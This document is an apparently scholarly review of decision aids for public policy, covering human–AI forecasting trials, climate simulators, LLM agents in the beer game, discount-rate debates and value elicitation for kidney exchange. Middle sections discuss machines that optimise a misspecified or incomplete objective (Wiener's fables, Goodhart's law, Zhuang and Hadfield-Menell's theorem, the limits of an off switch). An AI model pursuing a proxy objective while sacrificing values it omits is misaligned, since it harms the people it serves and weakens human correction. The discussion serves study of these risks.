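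Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons, so dividing the work may help. By 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle the matter. *AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains over people alone where the AI explained its answers, which the 2024 review had not. The experiments differ in many other respects, so the division of labour or the explanations may not have caused the gains.

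The results also vary so much between experiments that neither average is a reliable forecast for a particular agency. The relative skill of the person and the machine is a better guide. If people keep the final choice and machines improve faster than people do, the 2024 pattern implies that the pair will fall further behind the machine alone, even while doing better than the person alone.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the quality of the advice matters. In the study, 991 people forecast six real events with help from an LLM. One group's assistant followed the practices of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. A second group's assistant was designed to give poor advice, with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). A control group used an older model that gave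 no numerical predictions.

Both newer assistants, one with good forecasting instructions and one with poor ones, improved accuracy over the control group by 24 to 28 per cent. Good instructions therefore can't account for most of the benefit. The poor assistant may still have supplied useful facts, or talking to a capable model may have made people think harder. One question produced extreme results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the poor one by 29 per cent, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. The control group also had an assistant, which used a weaker LLM, so the trial doesn't measure the benefit of having an LLM at all.

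### Climate simulators

A climate simulator shows what a choice would lead to and leaves the choosing to the user. Dutt and Gonzalez (2011), in *Human control of climate change*, built one that shows the atmosphere as a tank, with emissions flowing in and natural removal flowing out. The stock of carbon changes each year by a simple rule:

change = emissions − r × (C − 677)

The 53 students who used the simulator started with 769 billion tonnes of carbon in the atmosphere and tried to bring the level to within 15 billion of a target of 938 billion. Each year, nature removes a share, r, of the carbon above the pre-industrial level of 677 billion tonnes, so emissions have to equal r × (938 − 677) to hold the level at the target. That is 3.13 billion tonnes a year if r is 1.2 per cent and 4.18 billion if r is 1.6 per cent, compared with 8.18 billion at the start. The screen displayed the removal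 equation and its current values, so the students could have calculated the answer.

Each student made 50 decisions. Some students could revise emissions every two simulated years, and others every four. The table shows the median distance from the target in billions of tonnes.

| Natural removal | Years between decisions | Distance averaged over all decisions | Distance at the last decision |
|---|---|---|---|
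| 1.6 per cent | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1.6 per cent | 4 | 33 | 12 |
| 1.2 per cent | 2 | 53 | 8 |
| 1.2 per cent | 4 | 79 | 59 |

Dutt and Gonzalez describe the students' control as generally poor because the average distance from the target was above 15 billion tonnes in every group. This measure is harsh because everyone started 169 billion tonnes below the target and the simulator limited how fast emissions could change, so even a perfect player's average would include the years spent approaching the target. By the last decision, the median student in three of the four groups was inside the permitted range. In the fourth group, which had slow removal and infrequent decisions, the level kept swinging above and below the target, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Staying in the range was harder than reaching it. With slow removal, 78 per cent of students reached it at some point,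 but only 41 per cent then kept the level there for eight decisions in a row.

The experiment showed how well people steer with feedback, but it had no group without the simulator, so it couldn't show whether the feedback helps all 53 students who used it. In another experiment that Dutt and Gonzalez summarise, one group used the simulator before a pencil-and-paper task about stabilising CO₂, and another did only the task. Those who had used the simulator were less likely to assume that the CO₂ concentration follows the same curve as emissions. But the task repeated the problem they had just practised, so they might have remembered a solution without understanding why it worked.

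*Experience in a Climate Microworld* (Kumar and Dutt, 2018) randomly assigned 100 students at an Indian technical institute to practise with a climate simulator or do an unrelated task of the same length. The simulator groups then made fewer mistakes when drawing an emission path on paper, whether their practice problems had varied in cover story or in the underlying pattern. In a third experiment, with 60 participants, people who could try out emission paths in the simulator during the paper task also made fewer mistakes than those without it. This is the most direct evidence that a simulator can work as a decision aid, though the experiment measured whether people drew a correct sketch and not whether they chose a good policy.

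In the World Climate exercise, participants play delegates to the UN climate talks and negotiate emission cuts. A simulation model called C-ROADS immediately shows the expected effect of their pledges on the climate. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga et al., 2018) surveyed more than 2,000 participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were more eager to learn and act. People whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more willing to act.

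These surveys compare participants with themselves rather than with a control group that did something else, so the gains could come from the role-play, the simulation model, the organiser's enthusiasm or a wish to give the expected answers. Sessions without C-ROADS would help separate the effect of the role-play from that of the model. The surveys also measure knowledge and motivation, not the quality of decisions. A delegate can leave well informed and eager to act after signing an agreement that misses its target. To assess the decisions, researchers could run every agreement through the model, including those from groups that negotiated without it, and compare how close each came to the target.

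A simulator can also mislead if its model is wrong. Suppose a government uses Dutt and Gonzalez's model, believes that nature removes 1.6 per cent of the excess each year, and settles on emissions of 4.18 billion tonnes. If the true rate is 1.2 per cent, the level will eventually stabilise at about 1,025 billion tonnes, 87 billion above the target and almost six times the permitted margin. Practice on the simulator would not reveal the mistake, because every run would use the same wrong rate.

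### LLM agents in the beer game

An adviser is most useful when its mistakes differ from the user's. The 95 per cent figure for the perfect judge in the bird task assumes that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to people's. If the AI had also been wrong about every image that people got wrong, even a perfect judge would have scored no higher than the 81 per cent that people reached alone. An LLM may have learned human errors from human writing. The beer game is a convenient way to test this because its players tend to neglect beer already on order.

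In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put LLM agents in all four roles. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases a week with no trend, and each agent tried to minimise its own costs. Orders still became more variable towards the factory, as they do with human players. Their variance rose by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain, depending on the model. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning had lower costs than simpler ones, but almost the same amplification. A simple rule that adjusted orders to recent demand produced no statistically significant amplification.

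When the agents could see stocks and backlogs elsewhere in the chain, their orders varied less, and they used this information more consistently than people had in earlier experiments. Jiang and colleagues also describe the agents as much less erratic than people, which is true of the averages. In one of their human comparison studies, the average order variance was 8,434 but the median was about 20, so a few extreme teams account for nearly all of the average. The simpler LLMs had medians of 19 and 23, close to the human median. The reasoning models did better, with medians of 12 and 14.

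*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of LLM teams with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. The best arrangement cut costs by up to 80 per cent. The results below are from 30 identical runs of each model without special help.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
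|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45 per cent |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52 per cent |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26 per cent |

Long and colleagues report that runs with GPT-5 mini cost 33 per cent less than the students and runs with Qwen-3 77 per cent less. The two percentages imply different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900, so the exact advantage is uncertain. With either average, the worst Qwen-3 run cost less than the average student team, but the worst GPT-5 mini run cost considerably more.

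In a further 30 runs with Qwen-3, customer demand and instructions were identical, but the orders still diverged. The differences grew from the shop to the factory and from week to week, because each unusual order changed the stocks and backlogs that later decisions depended on. Long and colleagues tried to remove the variation by sampling each decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, which would work if the model had a sound ordering policy and made occasional random slips. The variation remained, and they attribute it to the lack of a stable policy, with systematic errors such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer on order. Neglecting beer on order is also the error Sterman found in people.

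Other measures worked better. A budget that capped each agent's orders cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 per cent for Qwen-3. Further training on simulated supply chains, with a reward based on the cost of the whole chain, improved reliability most.

Neither experiment tested people who consulted an LLM before placing an order. The experiments do show that an LLM can make the same error as people and still, depending on the model, incur far lower costs than human teams. They also suggest a danger in using an LLM as an adviser, since a manager who asks only once cannot tell how different a second answer would have been.

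### Biases in LLM advisers

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions with LLMs, including the beer game. The models often reproduced the average human bias, but the spread of their answers often differed from people's. The spread matters when many people consult the same system. If a hundred managers make different mistakes, some cancel out, but if they all follow one adviser with a consistent bias, the mistakes add up. The study tested older models without step-by-step reasoning, so its results are a weak guide to the advisers of late 2026.

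*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found no reliable tendency for more capable models to be less biased by context when making choices. Twelve LLMs chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one in a set of 140,000 questions. Some questions presented the purchase as a treat and others as routine. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the better product when the purchase was presented as a treat.

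The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models was about three times as sensitive to this framing as the smallest, but the two largest of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering did not reduce the effect and significantly increased it in two of the four. Two commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were on average more sensitive than the largest Qwen model.

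Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since a good adviser should take into account a shopper's stated wish for an upgrade. The source of the money is a better test for error. Some questions said that the buyer would pay with a gift card and others from a bank account, and the buyer would keep any unspent balance either way. The models chose the better product 36 per cent more often with the gift card, although it made the purchase no cheaper. An official could have the same problem if an LLM's choice of flood plan depended on which budget would pay for it.

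These product choices do not test scope insensitivity, because the number of things bought never changes. The bird survey could be adapted to test it. Researchers would ask an LLM about each of the three numbers of birds in many separate conversations, then calculate the exponent from its average answers. Putting all three numbers in one conversation would make the comparison too easy. Researchers would also need to change the species and the story, since the model's training data may include descriptions of the original survey and the expected answer.

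An LLM that passed might still give poor advice about scale. Its answers could be strictly proportional to the number of birds when the user cares only about the survival of the species, and so give that number a weight the user doesn't.

### Short tasks with known answers

Nearly all these trials lasted minutes or hours, and the researchers could score the results because they had fixed the objective beforehand. A hotel review was either fake or genuine, Dutt and Gonzalez chose the carbon target, and players of the beer game had a cost to minimise. Such trials can show that an aid improves predictions or control, but not that it helps people decide what to aim for.

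The wording of even a simple objective can affect how well an agent performs. Long and colleagues first told their agents to minimise total costs, then told them to minimise a weighted average of the costs of backlogs and stock. The second wording cut costs by 44 per cent for the older GPT-4o mini but made a negligible difference for more advanced models. The researchers could tell which wording was better because the game keeps a running total of costs in dollars. A river authority would have no such total for comparing two descriptions of an objective that includes lives, homes and wetlands.

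Short trials also leave out most of what happens when an organisation relies on an aid for years. The results in *AutoAnalysis* don't establish how working with AI affects skills or the performance of whole organisations. An engineer who checks a model's forecasts every day may learn where it fails, or may lose the ability to forecast without it. Students using the climate simulator could make 50 decisions in half an hour and see the result of each, while a real government may wait decades to see the effects of one.

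Researchers could test some aspects of valuing even without a right answer. They could ask officials how many homes a life is worth, have them rank several flood plans with or without an aid, and count the rankings that contradict their earlier answers. They could also leave an outcome, such as the effect on a wetland, out of the aid's calculations and record how many officials notice. Fewer contradictions or missed outcomes would be a real improvement, whatever weights the official and the aid use.

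Trials usually compare a person using the aid with the aid alone, which would miss the second kind of improvement. In the opening example, an aid that weights a life as 200 homes and ignores the wetland ranks plan A first. An official who overrides it and chooses plan B has chosen correctly by the residents' values, but a trial that scores only lives and homes would record that choice as a loss caused by the official.

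## Theoretical arguments about encoding objectives

In the trials of computer aids, researchers set the objective before anyone began work, but a river authority has to set its own. Planners, philosophers and computer scientists have given several reasons to doubt that anyone can fully write down such a large objective, and economists have shown how much can depend on a single number in it.

### Wicked problems

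Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, divided problems into tame and wicked ones. In a tame problem, such as solving an equation, everyone can tell what the task is and whether someone has completed it. Wicked problems, which include most questions of public policy, have no definitive formulation, because people describe the problem with a solution already in mind. A river authority that thinks its problem is a river that overflows will compare flood walls, while one that thinks the problem is houses in the wrong place will compare ways of moving people out. Wicked problems also have no natural end point, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. Because large projects leave permanent traces, planners can't try one out and then start again.

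Rittel and Webber also held that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, and that it makes no sense to call a policy "optimal" until someone has imposed severe qualifications. A decision-support system needs such qualifications because it can't rank anything without a list of options, a boundary around the problem and a set of weights. Once the authority has accepted these, the system can correctly rank plan A first, but that ranking will mean little to a resident who wanted help to leave the valley, because the list didn't include that option.

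The argument limits what a ranking can establish, but rankings can still be useful because parts of a wicked problem are tame. There is a right answer to how deep the water will be at a particular bridge next March, even if there is none to what the flood scheme is for. The objective is harder to specify because, as Grisogono notes, goals in complex problems are often unrealistic, vague or unstated.

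### Values without a common measure

When a weighted sum compares two plans, either one scores higher or they tie. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, deny that these are the only possibilities. Suppose the authority's members study the two flood plans and can't say that either is better. If they thought the plans exactly equal, one more home saved under plan B would make B the better plan. If they are still undecided after that improvement, they did not think the plans were equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them.

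The same hesitation could mean that the members have a definite weight and don't know what it is. A computer can allow for either interpretation by using a range of weights. Suppose the members accept any weight from 50 to 200 homes per life and call a plan better only if it wins at every weight in that range. The extra home moves the weight at which the plans tie from 100 to 100.025, still well inside the range, so neither plan wins. "No ranking" then accurately describes the members' values, but the members still don't know which plan to build. Somebody has to narrow the range to get a recommendation, and the members may mistake that person's choice for a discovery about what they wanted.

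### The discount rate

One of the most disputed weights in public policy is the discount rate, which economists use to compare money now with money later:

present value = future amount / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years. At 3 per cent, £103 a year from now is worth £100 today. Small differences in the rate have large effects over a century. A trillion dollars of climate damage in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today at 1.4 per cent and about $12 billion at 4.5 per cent. Someone who uses the lower rate would spend about twenty times as much to prevent the same damage.

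*Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives 1.4 per cent as the preferred rate of Nicholas Stern, the chief author of the *Stern Review*, which the British government published in 2006. The review called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this conclusion depended on how little the review discounted the future. A standard formula, given here for a constant population, shows what goes into the rate:

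r = ρ + αg

Consumption per person grows at rate g. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the yearly reduction in the weight given to people's welfare merely because they live later. The parameter α measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If α is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if α is 2.25, about a fifth as much. The first row of the table uses Stern's figures. The last row is an illustration that combines slightly faster growth with the 3 per cent time preference at which Nordhaus started his own model.

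| Time preference (ρ) | α | Growth (g) | Discount rate (r) | Present value of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 1.3 per cent | 1.4 per cent | $249 billion |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 1.5 per cent | 1.6 per cent | $204 billion |
| 3.0 per cent | 1 | 1.5 per cent | 4.5 per cent | $12 billion |

Growth is an empirical matter, and statisticians will eventually know whether 1.3 or 1.5 per cent was the better forecast. But no measurement can show how much a person born in 2100 ought to count, so the rate of time preference is an ethical choice. That choice accounts for most of the fall in present value in this example. Changing the growth forecast lowers the value from $249 billion to $204 billion, and changing the rate of time preference then lowers it to $12 billion.

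Nordhaus also classes α as normative, and the carbon price his model recommends depends heavily on it. With a time preference of 3 per cent, the model recommended a price of about $17 per ton of carbon in 2005. Changing only the time preference, to Stern's 0.1 per cent, raised the price to $159. Nordhaus then kept the 0.1 per cent and raised α to 2.25 so that the model matched observed savings and returns on capital. The price fell back to about $20. Someone can therefore give future generations almost equal weight and still recommend a low carbon price, because they expect those generations to be much richer. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, attributed the Stern Review's conclusions to the combination of near-zero time preference and a specific utility function.

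Observing the return on capital does not settle whether it should constrain the ethical numbers. A family's savings show how it provides for itself and perhaps its children, which may have little to do with what it owes to strangers in 2150. At a constant time preference of 3 per cent, a person living 100 years from now counts about a nineteenth as much as a person today, and many people would find that hard to defend. Nordhaus thought the opposite assumption also had absurd results. He calculated that Stern's method would justify paying about $7 trillion, or 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, to prevent a loss of 0.01 per cent of output that began in 2200 and lasted for ever. A simpler calculation with constant population still gives about 8 per cent.

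Ethical arguments exist on both sides. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (Beckerman and Hepburn, 2007) criticised Stern for ignoring agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume in which people may owe more to those close to them than to strangers. The empirical side is also less settled than the formula suggests. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's low rate but argued that economists knew much less than they assumed about which interest rate to use. In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) noted that environmental goods may become more expensive relative to other goods, which would raise the value of future damage before any discounting.

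Nordhaus quotes a warning from the economist Tjalling Koopmans that nobody can comfortably choose a rate of time preference before knowing what the alternatives imply. If Koopmans was right, people need to see what a weight leads to before they can say whether they accept it, so they can't simply specify their values first and calculate afterwards.

### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered what could happen if people gave a machine the wrong objective and found out too late. He described checkers programs that reviewed past games and adjusted the weights they gave to features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that machines could find strategies their designers had not foreseen and finish a task before anyone understood how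 they were doing it.

Norbert Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, since humanity would not survive enough real wars to provide the data. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation. Wiener also retold *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 without saying how it should come, and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

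Wiener advised people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started to be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This warning applies only to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene in time. By contrast, an authority that receives a recommendation in January and starts building in June has months to object.

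But slow decisions can also meet Wiener's condition. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could have stopped production on any day but went bankrupt because he learned about the unsold stock six months too late. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls because he can't feel where his limbs are. Similarly, if the authority learns that its embankments are drying out the wetland only after the birds have gone, the months it had for objections will not have helped. Wiener's cases are fables and thought experiments, so they show how such a failure could happen but not how often it does.

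### Why the highest score disappoints

A proxy can disappoint even when it is right on average and nobody misuses it. Suppose a computer rates many flood plans, and each rating has two parts:

score = true value + error

Assume that the two parts of a score, true value and error, are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in scores then comes from error, so a plan's expected true value is half its score. The table shows averages over many searches.

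| Plans compared | Highest score | True value of that plan | True value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

A plan ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its score is large and positive. Searching longer still helps, since the winner among 1,000 plans is about twice as good as the winner among ten. But the gap between the winner's score and its true value also roughly doubles, from 1.1 to 2.3. Halving every score would correct the authority's expectations without changing the ranking.

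The ranking does change if the computer's scores are more accurate for some plans than for others. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected value of 2, while a score of 3.5 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 2.8, so the authority should choose the plan with the lower score.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 contains a data-entry mistake that adds 10 to its score. A search of ten plans will rarely include one. A search of 1,000 will include at least one about 63 per cent of the time, and a plan with the mistake will then win almost regardless of its merits. The average true value of the winner falls from 2.3 to about 1.0, slightly less than the authority would get by comparing only ten plans.

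These calculations are the mildest version of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. A common paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the calculations, a harder search finds more of the errors while the relation between score and value stays the same, but Goodhart was concerned that the relation itself breaks down. If a government funds flood walls according to the number of homes they would protect, a developer has a reason to build more homes behind a proposed wall. The new homes raise the wall's score and put more people where a breach would drown them.

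### What an objective leaves out

An objective that omits something people value can cause harm without either kind of error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about such omissions. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its score as far as the limits allow.

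The theorem has two main conditions:

1. For any level of utility, the possible states of the world that reach it form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The worse the outcome in question, the lower it must be able to fall.

Under these conditions, every incomplete objective in the model eventually leads to an arbitrarily bad outcome. The proof starts from the highest-scoring state that is still acceptable to the person. The machine can raise that score further by giving up a little more of an omitted attribute, so the highest possible score must lie outside the acceptable states.

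They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The system maximises only revenue and quality, raising them together. The designer would at first see real improvement, as the total rises to 20 when all four equal 5. The total then falls to about 14, when revenue and quality have reached 7.1 and the other two are at zero. In this version none of the four can fall below zero, which limits the damage.

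The first condition excludes the simple weighted sum if trade-offs also happen at a fixed rate. Suppose a life is always worth 200 homes and the authority can always save one more life by giving up 100 homes. A system that counts only lives would do more good with every step, even though it ignores homes. In the theorem, leaving something out of the objective becomes ruinous because values and rates of exchange change along the way. For example, losing the valley's tenth wetland is worse than losing its first.

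Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work under additional assumptions about the smoothness and shape of the value and cost functions. If the machine holds constant every attribute its objective omits, and the objective assigns the right value to the rest, any rise in the machine's score is a real gain. This is difficult because nobody has written down the long list of attributes to protect. An off switch alone guarantees very little, because a machine that behaves as badly as possible can do harm immediately. The only safe policy in that case is never to turn it on.

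Regularly revising the objective does better. The argument assumes that the machine wastes nothing, so it reduces one attribute only to gain more of another. The person chooses an objective containing the attributes that matter most at the moment, meaning those where a small increase adds the most value for the resources it uses. Small changes are then improvements, and the person can choose a new objective before the machine goes too far. This works only if the world changes slowly compared with how often the person revises the objective. Combining revision with protection for the attributes left out of the objective leads to the best possible state, but requires the assumptions behind both methods.

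All the versions with revision need a person who can tell what matters most at each revision. This is hard if Simon was right that people generally lack a set of weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the limits of human rationality, and how to combine many people's preferences, to future work.

The theorem also describes a machine that acts by itself and optimises as strongly as it can. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works on reducing risk by limiting how strongly a system optimises. A committee that chooses once between two flood plans is far from that extreme, though a ministry that ranks towns by homes protected per pound and funds the top of the list every year for thirty years is closer to it.

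### The case for explicit weights

An official who decides without a computer faces all these difficulties too. She may forget the wetland, rely on a misleading proxy or find lives and homes impossible to compare, but she still has to approve one plan. Her choice depends on how much weight she gives to each, and nobody can check that weight because she never stated it. Experiments on elicitation suggest that it may also change with the wording of the question.

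Such changes can cause avoidable losses whatever the right weight is. Suppose she gives up 150 homes to save one life in the first valley, but refuses to give up 60 homes to save one life in the second. Reversing both decisions would save the same number of lives and 90 more homes. Applying one written weight in both valleys would have prevented this loss.

Writing weights down also lets critics test how much they matter. Nordhaus disagreed strongly with the *Stern Review*, but he could change one number in his own model and report that the carbon price rose from $17 to $159. He contrasted the review with President George W. Bush's 2001 letter opposing the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited emissions. He could discern no economic analysis behind the letter, which gave its critics no number to change. Explicit weights can also end an argument early. If two members of the river authority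 value a life at 120 and 300 homes, they both prefer plan A and don't need to resolve the difference.

The reply is strong, but a published number is not always easy to inspect. Nordhaus complained that it was "virtually impossible for mortals" outside the modelling team to understand the Stern Review's detailed results. He ran his own model with the review's time preference instead, and couldn't explain why the review's carbon price of $311 was still about twice his result. In *Reviewing the Stern Review Again*, Quiggin (2006) objected to a *New York Times* article that confused near-zero time preference with a near-zero discount rate on money. The review's discount rate on money was 1.4 per cent, so readers of the article could have formed a firm opinion about a rate that Stern never used.

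Omissions are harder to dispute than weights because they don't appear in the list. Hofmann and Hahn (2007), in *Is it Appropriate to Use the Objective, Rational Decision-Making Framework*, warned that people can question an "objectively best" solution only from outside the framework that produced it. Writing about military decision support, they wanted designers to stop claiming objectivity and make their models understandable to non-experts, who could then debate the reasoning as well as the data. In one method they describe, planners list their assumptions, identify those that are both crucial and fragile, and choose signs that would warn them if one was failing. The river authority could treat "no other outcome matters much" as such an assumption and measure the water level in the wetland as a warning sign.

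Publishing weights also has drawbacks. A developer who knows the funding formula can build to suit it, which is harder when officials use unstated judgement. Anything the formula omits is left out in every valley, whereas different officials would probably forget different things. Council members may also agree on plan A only because nobody has made them say what a life is worth, so stating the weights could end their agreement. Publishing weights can therefore change decisions in ways its supporters didn't intend, though this doesn't make hidden weights more accurate.

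An LLM adviser will supply weights if asked, but those weights may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. To check, the authority would have to calculate the weighted sum with them and see whether the recommended plan still ranks first.

The reply works best where somebody can change the objective after it is in use. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives for AI systems with commercial contracts, which can't cover every eventuality either. People who draft contracts sometimes leave gaps on purpose and expect a third party, such as a court, to fill them later with better information. A river authority could likewise let an independent panel add the wetland to the calculation. The panel would need to learn about the wetland before the embankments were finished.

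## Experiments on eliciting values and writing objectives

A river authority has to get its weights from people before it can publish them, and analysts mostly use one of three methods. In direct rating, people say how important each goal is, often by dividing 100 points among the goals. In swing weighting, they rank and score the improvement from the worst outcome to the best on each goal. In repeated pairwise choice, they choose between two options at a time, and a statistical model finds the weights that best fit their choices.

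### Swing weighting and its distortions

Suppose the authority's chair imagines a plan with the worst result available on each measure, which would save 60 lives and 2,000 homes and dry out 1,000 hectares of wetland. She can raise one result to the best available, and she chooses to save 40 more lives. That improvement gets 100 points. She values sparing the wetland 60 per cent as much, so it gets 60 points, and saving 4,000 more homes gets 50.

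| Goal | Move from worst to best | Points | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 60 to 100 saved | 100 | 2.5 per life |
| Wetland | 1,000 hectares lost to none | 60 | 0.06 per hectare |
| Homes | 2,000 to 6,000 saved | 50 | 0.0125 per home |

Dividing each goal's points by the size of its move gives the weights. A life counts as much as 200 homes and a hectare as much as nearly five homes, although nobody asked her for either number. Plan A scores 100 because it has the best result for lives and the worst for the other two goals. Plan B scores 60 + 50 = 110 and ranks first.

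The points apply to the moves, not the goals, and this is easy to forget. Suppose engineers redesign plan A's embankments so that they dry out only 200 hectares. The wetland move is now a fifth of its former size and deserves 12 points, so plan A wins by 100 to 62. If the chair still gives it 60 points, plan B wins by 110 to 100, and the authority in effect values each hectare at 24 homes. Decision analysts call this mistake range insensitivity.

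Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, review the experiments that found this insensitivity to range. They advise against asking people to rate importance directly. Swing weighting makes people consider the range, but they can still adjust their weights too little, so analysts check the weights against selected trade-offs. For example, an analyst could ask the chair how many homes she would give up to save one life. If she said 30 but her weights implied a different number, she would need to reconsider at least one of her answers.

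Goals also tend to gain weight when someone splits them into parts. A committee might give every goal on its list the same weight, which is an extreme case of what the review calls the equalizing bias. If the goals are lives, homes and wetland, lives get a third of the weight, and plan B wins under the original design because it is better for the other two. If someone then splits lives into children, working adults and pensioners, the list has five goals and lives get 60 per cent of the weight. Plan A now wins, provided it saves more people in each age group, even though no member has changed their mind.

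These are worst cases. The review gives the direction of both biases but not their typical size, and it notes that other researchers have criticised the set-up of the splitting experiments. One of its remedies is to assign weights in stages. The committee would first weigh lives against homes and wetland, then divide the weight for lives among the age groups, so lives would keep their third of the total weight however many groups there were.

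Correcting one bias can worsen another. People who list their own objectives tend to overlook important ones, and prompting them with general categories produces a fuller list. But if the prompts add more items about wildlife than about housing, and a committee then scores item by item, wildlife counts for more in the total. People also give a proxy, such as tonnes of pollution, more weight than the health effects it stands for. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend weighting the health effects and using a model to link them to the pollution.

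### Turning kidney choices into weights

In pairwise choice, people choose between two options instead of giving points. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, applied this method to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Algorithms find the swaps, often using weights that a committee has set ad hoc.

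The researchers first asked 100 online participants to name four characteristics that a kidney policy should take into account and four that it should not. Age drew 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour drew 53 and 5, and general health 44 and 9. The researchers kept these three and dropped the rest, including whether a patient had dependants, which drew 18 and 5. They acknowledge that participants may not have mentioned some characteristics that they would have accepted if asked directly.

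Another 289 people then chose who should get a single kidney in all 28 pairings of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, took one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the choices into a score p for each patient:

probability of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

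The young, healthy light drinker's score was set at 1 as the reference point. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer scored 0.24, and the old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. According to the model, people would choose the first patient over the second 81 per cent of the time (1/1.24).

Such a score reflects how often people prefer one option, not how much better they think it is. If every respondent preferred saving 101 people to saving 100, the first option would get a far higher score for one extra life. Freedman and colleagues also had no responses comparing different numbers of patients, so they used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the maximum number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

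In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, it matched the highest-scoring type almost twice as often as the lowest. Nearly all the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. When the researchers kept the order of the patients but replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 0.993, the results hardly changed.

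The exact numbers mattered little because the algorithm used them only to break ties. If it had maximised the total score instead, one patient of the top type would have counted as much as 361 patients of the bottom type under the original scores, but only about as much as one such patient under the evenly spaced numbers. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Choosing weights for that purpose would require the views of patients, donors and surgeons.

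### The same choices ten times

Those 289 people each answered on one occasion. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, but the order of the patients and their characteristics varied to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, 52 of the 82 recruits gave enough answers to analyse.

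People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone favoured the same patient, but departed from it 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These percentages make the inconsistency look smaller than it is, because a person's usual answer is by definition the more frequent one. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spread suggests that two answers from the same person to the same controversial question would differ about a fifth of the time, compared with half the time if people answered by coin toss. A survey that asks each question only once can't detect this inconsistency.

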